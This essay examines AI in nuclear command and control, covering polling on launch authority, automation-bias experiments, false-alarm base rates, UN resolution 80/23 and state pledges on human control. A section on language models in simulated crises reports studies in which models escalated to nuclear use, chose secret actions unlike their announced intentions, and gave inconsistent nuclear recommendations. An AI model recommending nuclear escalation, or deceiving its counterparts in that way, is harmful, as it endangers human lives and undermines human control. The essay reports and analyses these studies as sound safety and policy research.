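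Under Donald Trump the parties have switched positions. A February 2026 AP-NORC poll, *Trust in Trump's decision making on the use of military force overseas*, found that 59 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in Trump to make the right decisions about using nuclear weapons, including 92 per cent of Democrats and 20 per cent of Republicans. The two polls asked different questions, one about a rule and the other about a particular president, but many people seem to judge the rule by who is president.

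Party loyalty explains only part of public opinion, though. During Trump's first term, the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (2019) took part in a survey about a bill that would have made the president wait for Congress to declare war before ordering a nuclear strike, unless the country had been attacked. The Center for Public Integrity reported that two-thirds of respondents supported the bill, including nearly six in ten Republicans, even though it would have restrained their own president. It is not obvious whether the exception for an attack would cover the case that worries people who study AI and false alarms, in which screens show incoming missiles but none has landed.

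People with military experience have doubts as well. In June 2025, while Israel and then the United States were bombing Iran, the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts surveyed 750 American veterans and serving personnel. According to UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority*, the share who thought the president should keep sole authority fell ten points over two weeks, to 32 per cent. If the researchers split the sample equally across three phases, each had only about 250 people, and a ten-point fall is near the limit of what chance could produce.

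The 32 per cent also needs careful interpretation, because the main alternative did not rule out sole authority. That option, which 47 per cent chose, permitted nuclear use only under "limited and extreme circumstances", and a president with sole authority could still be bound by that limit. When asked what kind of limits they wanted, 44 per cent of this group, or about a fifth of the whole sample, wanted someone besides the president to authorise a launch. Lex International, which works for a treaty on autonomous weapons, helped to fund the survey, so the answer options deserve a close reading, though the funding is no reason to discard the results.

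Seventy-nine per cent of Americans say a human should make the final decision to use lethal force, but this does not mean they endorse the way their country makes nuclear decisions. Many of them would like more humans involved. The Nobel laureates who met in Chicago asked for at least two people to take part in any nuclear decision, and that request may have been closer to public opinion than anything they wrote about AI.

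### Whether officials listen

In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Herzog (2025) tested whether public opinion affects the advice that officials would give about using nuclear weapons. The participants were 103 British members of parliament and 826 government employees in policy roles, 420 of them American and 406 British. They had to imagine advising the president or prime minister during a crisis.

In one scenario, Iran had killed thousands of American or British troops and local civilians with missiles and chemical weapons, and the leader was choosing between a nuclear and a conventional response. Some participants read that 81 per cent of their fellow citizens supported nuclear retaliation, and others read that 81 per cent opposed it. The share of American officials likely to advise a nuclear strike was 34 per cent when the public was opposed and 57 per cent when it was in favour. The figures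 were 26 and 42 per cent for British officials, and 19 and 35 per cent for members of parliament. The difference among members of parliament fell just short of statistical significance because there were so few of them in the sample.

These are large effects for a single line about a poll. They would probably be smaller in practice, since the public is rarely 81 per cent in favour of anything to do with nuclear weapons, and a real adviser would have much more to consider. But Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo found a similar effect among members of Israel's parliament, who were 16 percentage points more willing to support military strikes on Lebanon when they believed the public did too.

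Public opinion mattered less after an enemy used nuclear weapons first. In a second scenario, North Korea had fired two nuclear missiles, at an aircraft carrier group and the South Korean port of Busan. Public support raised the share of participants who would advise nuclear retaliation by about ten points, but the effect was statistically significant only among the British officials. In a third scenario, participants judged whether India would carry out a nuclear threat against Pakistan. All three groups found the threat more believable if the Indian public supported it.

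Campaigners usually hope that the public will restrain leaders, but it could also push them towards using nuclear weapons. Its influence is hard to predict because people's answers about nuclear weapons depend on the question as much as their answers about killer robots do. In a UMass Amherst survey of 1,500 Americans, 83 per cent said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on an area full of civilians. Yet when Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described a hypothetical war with Iran, more than half of Americans preferred a nuclear attack on an Iranian city to a costly ground invasion. Charli Carpenter, who runs the UMass Amherst lab, and Alexander Montgomery later found that people were less willing to attack a city in that scenario if researchers first reminded them of the rules against targeting civilians. That result should encourage campaigners, because they can remind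 people of those rules.

The experiments are a poor guide to how public opinion would affect decisions during a false alarm. A president with a few minutes to respond to a warning would have no time to consult the public, or a new poll to look at. Public opinion could only have an effect earlier, when governments choose which software to buy and whether to keep launch on warning. No experiment has tested whether officials would listen to the public about those choices.

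## Whether a human in the loop is enough

Governments usually answer worries about AI in nuclear command by promising that a person will decide. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised this in some form. Campaigners such as Daryl Kimball and Melissa Parke say a human decision is necessary but not enough. Whether it is enough depends on how much the person can still do when the decision reaches them.

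At a Pugwash conference in November 2025, Herbert Lin (2025) asked what "in the loop" would mean for a president whose only information came from AI-driven screens.

During the 2026 war against Iran, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report described its cargo as components for nuclear weapons. The analyst had used AI to prepare the report and had misidentified the cargo. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) relays this from CNN, which had four anonymous sources. Military planes were already in the air when someone found the mistake, according to *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026), and one source thought it had "almost started a war".

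People were in the loop at every stage, but they based their decisions on a mistaken belief about the ship's cargo. Keating calls the incident a textbook case of automation bias. That goes beyond the public evidence, because CNN did not explain how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad analysts failed to question their sources long before AI. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

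### The minutes and the people

An intercontinental missile takes half an hour or less to reach the United States. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that the president has less than 20 minutes of that time, while Keating estimates two or three. The two estimates probably cover different periods. The longer one seems to include the time officers spend checking the warning, which took them nearly six minutes in November 1979. Crews also need time at the end to launch US missiles from their silos. In South Asia the margin may be less than a minute, if Pakistan's account of the 2025 missile strike is right.

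In two or three minutes, a president could read a summary, ask a question or two and choose from a list of options. The president would not have time to find out why a program had classified a heat signature as a missile, or which options the planners had left out. Much of the control would therefore belong to whoever had designed the summary, perhaps years earlier.

AI can also reduce the number of people who see the evidence before it reaches a commander. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin describe how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven system to find targets with about twenty people. The team's performance was comparable to that of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed over two thousand. An officer still approves each strike, but far fewer people have had a chance to notice that something is wrong.

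American forces struck 1,000 targets, including the school in Minab, on the first day of the war against Iran, according to a Bloomberg report that Keating cites. Palantir has since changed Maven so that it re-examines the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. This may well help, but it responds to an error that human reviewers missed by adding more review by software.

A person can also be fully in control and still accept a bad system. The Israeli magazine +972 reported that soldiers in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a program for identifying Hamas members that was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that commanders had chosen what level of confidence to accept when using Lavender. If so, better training would not have solved the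 problem, because the operators were following the rules.

### Fewer false alarms, and more trust in them

A better warning system could leave people no safer. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack in a given period is 1 in 10,000. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and when there is no attack, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm. Over ten million periods, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 9 per cent of alarms would therefore be real.

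If AI cut false alarms tenfold, to about 1,000, and the system still detected 990 attacks, this would be a large improvement, but about half of all alarms would still be false.

A more accurate system may also make the officers who read its alarms less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose officers caught 99 per cent of the old system's 10,000 false alarms because they knew it was unreliable. About 100 would have got past them. If they trusted the new system more and caught only 90 per cent of its 1,000 false alarms, about 100 would still get past them, and the tenfold improvement would have achieved nothing. If they caught 80 per cent, about 200 would get past them, twice as many as with the old system.

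A second, independent warning system would do more than the AI. If each system had the original error rates and officers acted only when both reported an attack, the officers would detect about 980 of the 1,000 attacks, with about 10 false alarms. About 99 per cent of alarms would be real. Officers in 1979 and 1980 did something similar when they compared their screens with the sensors. But these figures hold only if the two systems fail independently. If one program merges the satellite and radar data and both screens show its output, its mistakes will appear on both.

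A leader's beliefs before the alarm matter just as much. If the chance of attack were 1 in 100, as it might be in a severe crisis, an alarm from the original system would be real about 91 per cent of the time. A leader who wrongly believed the chance was 1 in 100, when it was still 1 in 10,000, would be 91 per cent confident in an alarm that had only a 9 per cent chance of being real. Intelligence software that made a rival look more threatening could therefore make a false alarm more convincing even if it had no connection to the warning system, and a firebreak between AI and the launch system would not prevent this.

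### Cadets, civilians and bad advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe their experiment as the first direct test of automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they gave an aircraft-recognition task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a plane was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They could change their answer after hearing an adviser's opinion. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been extensively tested, and whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

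In the easier rounds, anyone could check the AI's advice against the picture. Members of the public followed the AI into a wrong answer in 9.0 per cent of these rounds, and cadets in 3.9 per cent. These figures seem to include rounds in which the AI was right, which would partly explain why they are low. When the researchers counted only the rounds in which it was wrong, and adjusted for differences such as age, skill and attitudes to AI, the figures were 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets.

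The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. That figure probably overstates their distrust. The researchers counted participants as following advice only if they changed their answer, but seem to have included rounds in which the participant and the AI agreed from the start, because the number of rounds analysed is close to the total in which an AI gave any advice. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

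The lower rate among cadets suggests that training may help, but doesn't prove it. The researchers could not assign people at random to a military education. The cadets also knew more about AI and were better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice rounds against the public's 52. With two possible answers, 52 per cent is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. But the researchers had surveyed the public three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools.

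Some of the effect may not be specific to AI. Across the experiment, cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of rounds with an AI adviser and 6.1 per cent with a human one. Describing the adviser as extensively tested made more difference, raising the rate from 4.6 to 8.5 per cent. The researchers see this as good judgment, which it is if the description is true. But nobody can test a program on real nuclear attacks, so an officer who trusted one because of its "extensive testing" might be relying on tests of a different task.

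Teaching officers to doubt the machine would not be enough either. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The experiment did not put participants under comparable stress. It also did not test for another common form of automation bias, in which people miss a problem because the software failed to flag it.

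Even if West Point's training works, it helps the officers who check a warning more than the president who acts on it, because presidents don't take the course.

### Accurate information, badly used

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 2026, Slovic and Lin argued that a leader could make a disastrous decision even when the AI's information is accurate and officers handle it well, because AI can amplify weaknesses in human judgment. Their main example is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. A president may know that a strike would kill two million people but not feel that this is much worse than killing a hundred thousand.

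Slovic and Lin describe a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner. Among those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent preferred it to continuing the war. Among those told it would kill 2 million, support was only four percentage points lower, at 27.6 per cent.

The researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side, one killing 100,000 people and the other 2 million. Support for the larger strike fell to 5.1 per cent, so the comparison had made people notice the difference. But total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40 per cent, mostly for the smaller strike, which looked more acceptable next to the larger one.

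Nobody had lied to the participants, and they had as much time as they wanted, but the list of options alone changed their choices. A program that assembled options for a president could have the same effect, even if all its estimates were correct and the president made the final choice. Its designers might not realise that adding an extreme option had made a smaller nuclear strike more likely.

Human planners can do this too, and the experiment did not involve AI. Slovic and Lin expect the flood of AI-generated reports to make the problem worse. McDermott (2026) adds that AI models often magnify human biases because human output went into building them. Both predictions are reasonable, but the experiment supports only the part about human judgment. Nobody has yet compared leaders who receive options from AI with leaders who receive them from staff.

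The experiment also complicates the usual case for relying on human judgment, which is that a person will bring restraint that a machine lacks, as Petrov did. But Petrov had to judge whether a warning was real, not weigh the deaths of two million people against the lives of his own country's soldiers. People may be better at the first kind of decision than the second. A well-designed program might help with the second by showing consequences that a hurried leader would overlook, but the results above suggest that its designers would need to test the display on people first.

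### Language models in simulated crises

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are one kind of software that might draw up such options. Researchers have tested how these models behave in simulated crises since at least 2024, when Rivera and colleagues had them play invented nations in war games. According to Jensen and colleagues, most of those models escalated, some started arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

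Those models are now old. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer ones in a more elaborate game, the King's College London study that critics of deterrence often cite. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each led one of two nuclear-armed rivals. Every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in all. This is how often each model reached each level:

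| Model | Nuclear signals, such as alerts | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played only fourteen times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 86 per cent means twelve of the fourteen. Gemini's 7 per cent is one game, in which it deliberately chose full nuclear war. GPT-5.2's 14 per cent is two games, and in both the accident rule turned a less extreme choice into full nuclear war.

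GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on deadlines. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight with a time limit. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one setting may become dangerous in another, so safety tests should vary the time pressure. He acknowledges that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else about those scenarios may explain part of the change. The result is still relevant to launch-on-warning decisions, which also have a deadline.

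The models' refusal to make concessions also meant that threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions.

The games began in a crisis and rewarded winning, and Payne gave some of the imaginary leaders risk-tolerant or unpredictable personalities, so a model advising a real president would not necessarily recommend a nuclear strike 86 per cent of the time.

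Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, ran a test closer to asking for advice. They gave eight models 76 written crisis scenarios and asked each to recommend one of five actions, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. They varied which country the model was advising, shuffled the options and asked every question five times. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of answers. They recommended nuclear threats more often, and the share of answers recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

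GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the gap between them can't be due only to the choice of models. Payne's games averaged about sixteen turns, which gave each side many chances to use a weapon. But if the turns were independent, even a 2 per cent chance on each one would lead a side to use a weapon in only about 28 per cent of games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the game itself, in which an opponent keeps escalating and a leader is about to lose.

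The most worrying result for decision support is that the models' answers were inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent of the questions, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An adviser who asked once would see one confident recommendation and could not know that asking again might have produced a different one. Consistency would not make the advice good, though, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

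The share of nuclear answers also depended on which country the models advised. Averaged across the models, it was 31 per cent for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share for three models, by up to 8 percentage points. Language may also matter, since Touchent found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

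These results support the campaigners' claim that a human decision is necessary, since it would be reckless to let software act alone when its answer can change from one run to the next. They are weaker evidence on whether a human is sufficient, mainly because neither study tested whether a person working with a model would notice bad advice. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, and experts might also have disagreed. Their multiple-choice format left out options such as consulting an ally or asking for more information. The results apply only to the model versions tested, and companies have since released newer ones.

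### What evidence would show real control

Neither a written policy nor a record of approvals can show that anyone would catch a mistake. If officers had accepted 500 recommendations in a row, the AI might have been right every time, or they might have stopped checking. Exercises with planted errors would show which was true. Some of the warnings that the AI marked as real would be false and others correct, so that a crew could not pass by rejecting everything. Other crews would do the same exercise without the AI to show whether it had helped.

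Such exercises would have to be frequent. If officers caught all of 30 planted errors, they might still be missing as many as one in ten. In the illustrative example above, that miss rate was enough to cancel a tenfold improvement in the warning system. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they missed fewer than one in a hundred, officers would have to catch about 300 in a row. Crews could manage that over several years, using equipment kept well away from the live displays because test software caused a false warning in 1979.

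No president will take part in 300 exercises, so the most useful evidence at that level would be whether the president had rehearsed at all, how many minutes remained when the briefing ended, and whether anyone had practised choosing to wait. Planners could also check whether presidents and their advisers chose differently when the options were reordered or an extreme option was left out. If they did, the decision would depend partly on how the list was drawn up.

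Other tests would cover the information itself. Engineers could feed the program false data from one sensor and see whether officers had a separate source that revealed the error. Reviewers could trace an assessment from the analyst to the president's briefing and check whether anyone along the way could tell that AI had helped write it. Tracing the assessment in the case of the Chinese ship might show whether the analyst trusted the software too much or would have made the same mistake without it. Staff could also ask a language model the same question many times and show the president's advisers how much the answers varied.

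Both the Arms Control Association's proposed agreements and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fail-safe reviews could require tests like these. A government could publish the share of planted errors its crews caught without revealing how the software works, though it might fear that a poor score would encourage an enemy. No nuclear-armed state appears to have published such a score.

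## What governments have agreed, and how far campaigners moved them

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form that people will stay in control of their nuclear weapons. The promises cover different things, and none is in a treaty. It is also hard to tell how much credit campaigners deserve, because the published text would look much the same whether a government made the promise because campaigners pressed for it or because its own officers had always wanted human control.

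The table gives the operative words in order. Most come from the Arms Control Association's July 2026 fact sheet, *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The December 2025 text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

| Date | Who made the statement | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | The United States, Britain and France, in a paper for that year's NPT review conference | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use |
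| September 2024 | Governments that endorsed the Seoul summit's "Blueprint for Action" | Almost the same words, introduced as "especially crucial" |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| December 2024 | The US Congress, in its defence act for 2025 | AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" |
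| December 2025 | 118 states in the General Assembly, none of them nuclear-armed | A demand that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems |
| February 2026 | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| May 2026 | The United States, in its report to the NPT review conference | A human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" |
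| May 2026 | Russia, in its report to the same conference (unofficial translation) | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" |

If a program reported incoming missiles and the president ordered a launch before any officer had time to check the report, the president would still have made the decision, as Biden and Xi promised, and crews would have carried it out, as Congress wanted. The three governments behind the 2022 paper would find it harder to show that they had kept their word, because nobody had controlled the step that informed the president. Campaigners worry most about that step, so the 2022 wording is the closest of the nuclear-armed states' pledges to what they want, although as far as anyone can tell, campaigners had little to do with it.

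### A pledge from inside governments

In early 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress had created, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also wanted American officials to discuss with Russia and China how AI might affect stability in a crisis. In June 2022 Britain's defence ministry promised to maintain "human political control" of British nuclear weapons however it used AI, and encouraged other nuclear-armed states to do the same. The joint paper with the United States and France followed two months later. That October, the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy used "a human 'in the loop'" in place of the joint paper's "human control and involvement".

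There is no public sign that officials in the three governments took the idea from ICAN, although the timing makes it possible, since ICAN had probably held its Geneva meeting on AI in 2019. The officials described human control as their "long-standing policy", which implies that nobody had to persuade them. They also left out the campaigners' word "meaningful". The Pentagon had defined a human in the loop in 2012, the year before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began.

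Campaigners may have had an indirect effect. The three governments wrote their paper, on responsible practices for nuclear-armed states, for a conference where most countries had no nuclear weapons and wanted progress on disarmament. They may have turned an existing policy into a public promise because of that audience. If so, decades of pressure for disarmament mattered more than any campaign about AI.

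### A sentence that disappeared and came back

The State Department put almost the same sentence in the first version of its political declaration on military AI in February 2023 and later removed it, though American policy on human control stayed the same. Kimball pointed out the omission but did not explain it. Officials may have wanted endorsements from many governments, most of which have no nuclear weapons, but that is a guess.

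This was an easy test of campaigners' influence, since the State Department only had to keep a sentence it had written itself. But campaigners may not have known about the change in advance, which would make the test less fair.

The sentence appeared again in September 2024, in an agreement from a summit on military AI in Seoul. AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that nearly 100 countries took part in the summit. The agreement was not binding, and China did not sign it. The organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

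South Korea held the summit with Britain, the Netherlands, Singapore and Kenya. Four of the five hosts had no nuclear weapons of their own, but they were promoting a pledge on nuclear use taken almost unchanged from the 2022 paper by three nuclear-armed governments. They had some success, because nuclear-armed Pakistan also endorsed the Seoul text. The summits have since lost momentum. After the next one, in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, Kimball said that American, Russian and Chinese support was lacking.

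### Biden, Xi and Congress

Two months after declining to sign in Seoul, China accepted a narrower pledge. The statement by Biden and Xi on 16 November 2024 covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information used to make it. Xi may have preferred the narrower wording, or a statement that presented China as the equal of the United States instead of one signatory among dozens, but neither explanation has much to do with campaigners.

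The American commission is again the closest precedent. It had recommended both the affirmation and the talks with China. The two governments published only short summaries of the meeting, so outsiders cannot tell who persuaded whom.

Influence on Congress is easier to trace, because legislators put their names on bills. Ed Markey, Ted Lieu and their colleagues introduced their bill against autonomous nuclear launch in 2023, and Congress adopted a statement on AI and nuclear weapons in section 1638 of the defence act in December 2024. The timing is consistent with the bill having influenced the statement, but the difference in wording counts against it. The bill would have cut off money for autonomous launches, while section 1638 is a statement of policy with no penalty and covers only the execution of the president's decisions. A program that gave the president false information would not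 obviously conflict with it.

If the 2023 bill helped produce section 1638, its sponsors got much less than they asked for. The launch ban that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 is closer to their aim.

### Mexico goes to the General Assembly

In 2025 states without nuclear weapons took the initiative. Mexico began consulting other governments in July, and in October it submitted a draft with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. All six are parties to the TPNW. The United Nations voting record lists ten more co-sponsors: Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Honduras, Indonesia and Ireland.

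Resolution 80/23 is not binding, but its language is strong. In the first of its four operative paragraphs, the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons.

In paragraph 2, the Assembly goes further and urges nuclear-armed states that have not yet done so to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control, and to state that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". A government that took "operationalizing" seriously would have to explain which steps a person controls, and how. Any reporting on this to international forums would be voluntary and subject to national security limits.

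In paragraph 3 the Assembly calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be worked out in existing disarmament forums. Paragraph 4 puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026. Mexico assured other delegations that the text would cost nothing and create no new process.

The sponsors made all this part of an argument for disarmament. In the preamble, the Assembly reaffirms that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only "absolute guarantee" against their use, and adds that measures to reduce nuclear risk "are not a substitute for nuclear disarmament". It also quotes the pledges made by Biden and Xi and by France and Britain, and urges other governments to make similar ones.

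One paragraph of the preamble is muddled. It lists "malfunction, exploitation or intrusion" among the technical limits of AI, though any computer can malfunction or be hacked. It also treats automation bias as a flaw in training data and software design rather than in the people who use the software. According to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the Swiss delegate made the same point about malfunctions and hacking, and added that the paragraph might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. Switzerland abstained on that paragraph but voted for the resolution.

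### The votes

The First Committee, which handles disarmament for the General Assembly, approved the draft on 31 October 2025, according to the UN record, by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, gives the date as 6 November, but delegates were already explaining their votes on 3 November. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*).

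No nuclear-armed state voted for it. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it both times, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Argentina and Burundi also voted against it both times, and the Central African Republic joined them in December.

Most of America's allies abstained in the committee, including Japan and all 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons of their own. Australia voted in favour. Among the hosts of the Seoul summit, Kenya and Singapore voted in favour, South Korea and the Netherlands abstained, and Britain voted against. All five had accepted human control in Seoul, where the text contained no request for nuclear-armed states to publish anything and did not tie the pledge to disarmament.

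The majority was almost the same size as the one for the Assembly's yearly resolution on the TPNW, which passed the same day by 119 to 45, with 12 abstentions. Mexico therefore seems to have won few votes from outside the treaty's usual supporters, though it did win over Switzerland, which had abstained on the treaty resolution in committee. The two votes differed more in the level of opposition, because many governments that vote against the treaty resolution abstained on the AI one.

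### Voting against a promise they had made

Britain, France and the United States voted against the resolution, which urged other governments to make the pledge the three had made in 2022. They explained their votes together. According to France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), they thought the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They then repeated their 2022 pledge.

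Their complaint has some merit. The preamble mentions the benefits of AI mainly for disarmament, such as verifying that states have eliminated their weapons, and doesn't mention that AI might reduce false alarms. But Australia and Switzerland also wanted more about the benefits and voted yes, while Japan raised the balance between risks and opportunities and abstained, so the complaint alone probably doesn't explain a vote against.

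Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists Britain, France, Russia and the United States as the governments that asked for votes on the resolution or parts of it. In the committee, all four then opposed paragraph 4, which only put the subject on the next year's agenda. They seem not to have wanted the Assembly to discuss their nuclear command systems at all, since a government that just wanted a more balanced text would have had a reason to welcome another discussion.

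The Trump administration also objected to UN involvement in AI generally, saying in a statement on a companion resolution about military AI that the United States would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, under Biden. The companion resolution passed by 167 to 5 in December. Britain and France did not vote against it, so they probably objected to Mexico's text more because of nuclear weapons than because of AI.

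Russia gave its reasons before the vote, in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate called the initiative premature and thought that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in any such discussion. Governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, so any commitment would be open to different interpretations.

The resolution defines neither term, so a general and a campaigner could both claim to support it. But paragraph 3 asks governments to develop common understandings, which might settle the definitions. Russia has also opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the phrase has no clear legal definition. A government that also opposes wider discussion of what such terms mean can keep raising this objection indefinitely.

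In January 2026, RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarised why China and Pakistan had abstained. China's reasons were similar to those of the Western nuclear powers. Pakistan thought the resolution missed dangers outside nuclear command and ignored differences in how states run their systems and what they disclose. Pakistan had some reason to look beyond nuclear command, since five months before the committee vote it had faced conventional Indian missiles with AI-based guidance.

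Egypt criticised the text as too weak. Its delegate said that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition in search of agreement, and that the nuclear-armed states "still elected to turn their back". Egypt also objected to the word "possible" in the title because it considered the risks real. Switzerland said the changes had helped to win its vote, but they did not win over any of the nuclear-armed states.

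### Did campaigners shape the resolution?

Campaigners' influence is more plausible for this resolution than for any other official text that includes states outside the TPNW. Mexico and Austria had hosted two of the conferences that led to the TPNW, and campaigners had worked with both governments on that treaty. Some of the arguments also match. ICAN had long insisted that reducing the extra risk from new technology is no substitute for disarmament. Zimbabwe (2025) said it supported the resolution "not as a license for any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons", which is similar to ICAN's concern that human control could make nuclear arsenals look respectable.

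The Assembly's wording also matches part of an earlier appeal. In July 2025 the Nobel laureates in Chicago asked for "meaningful and enhanced human control and oversight" of nuclear command. Mexico began its consultations that same month, and the Assembly later demanded "human control and oversight", without the two adjectives that would have made the demand stricter.

None of this shows that campaigners drafted anything. "Human control and oversight" is a common phrase, and governments at the UN were calling for nuclear disarmament decades before ICAN existed. When Mexico presented the draft, it thanked other delegations for their proposals and did not mention campaign groups, though diplomats rarely do in that setting. Notes from the consultations, or successive drafts showing who proposed each change, would be much better evidence.

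Campaigners may have done more to get the subject noticed. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, reported in its *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4* that more delegations than ever were worried about AI in nuclear command. Mozambique's delegate, for example, warned that "most of today's safeguards predate the age of algorithmic warfare". Delegates could have picked up this worry from campaigners, or from the news, which covered AI heavily by 2025.

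Ideas also moved the other way, since Kimball built his proposal for regular government reports on paragraph 2 of the resolution.

### Pledges after the resolution

Of the developments that followed resolution 80/23, India's statement in February 2026 is the most likely to have resulted from it. Vikram Misri, India's foreign secretary, made the statement at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva less than three months after the Assembly had asked for such statements, although India had abstained on the resolution. But India had already told the First Committee in October 2025 that human judgment and oversight were essential in military AI, according to *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) by ORF, an Indian think tank. The pledge was in line with existing policy, and ORF sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon, so India gave up little by making it.

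The American and Russian statements came in reports that the two governments wrote themselves for the NPT review conference, so the pledges did not depend on the conference reaching consensus. It failed to do so for the third time in a row. According to Kimball, the five nuclear-armed parties had insisted on removing any commitment to begin disarmament negotiations or even to hold "urgent" discussions. The last draft asked them only for "constructive dialogue".

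The American report is worded more loosely than the earlier policy, although the Arms Control Association treats it as a reaffirmation. In 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's report keeps the reference to informing and executing and adds "in all cases", but drops "all actions critical to". The earlier wording required a person to be involved in every critical step, while officials could argue that the new wording requires only a person somewhere in the process. The drafters may just have been shortening a long sentence, but an expert group of the kind Kimball wants could ask them.

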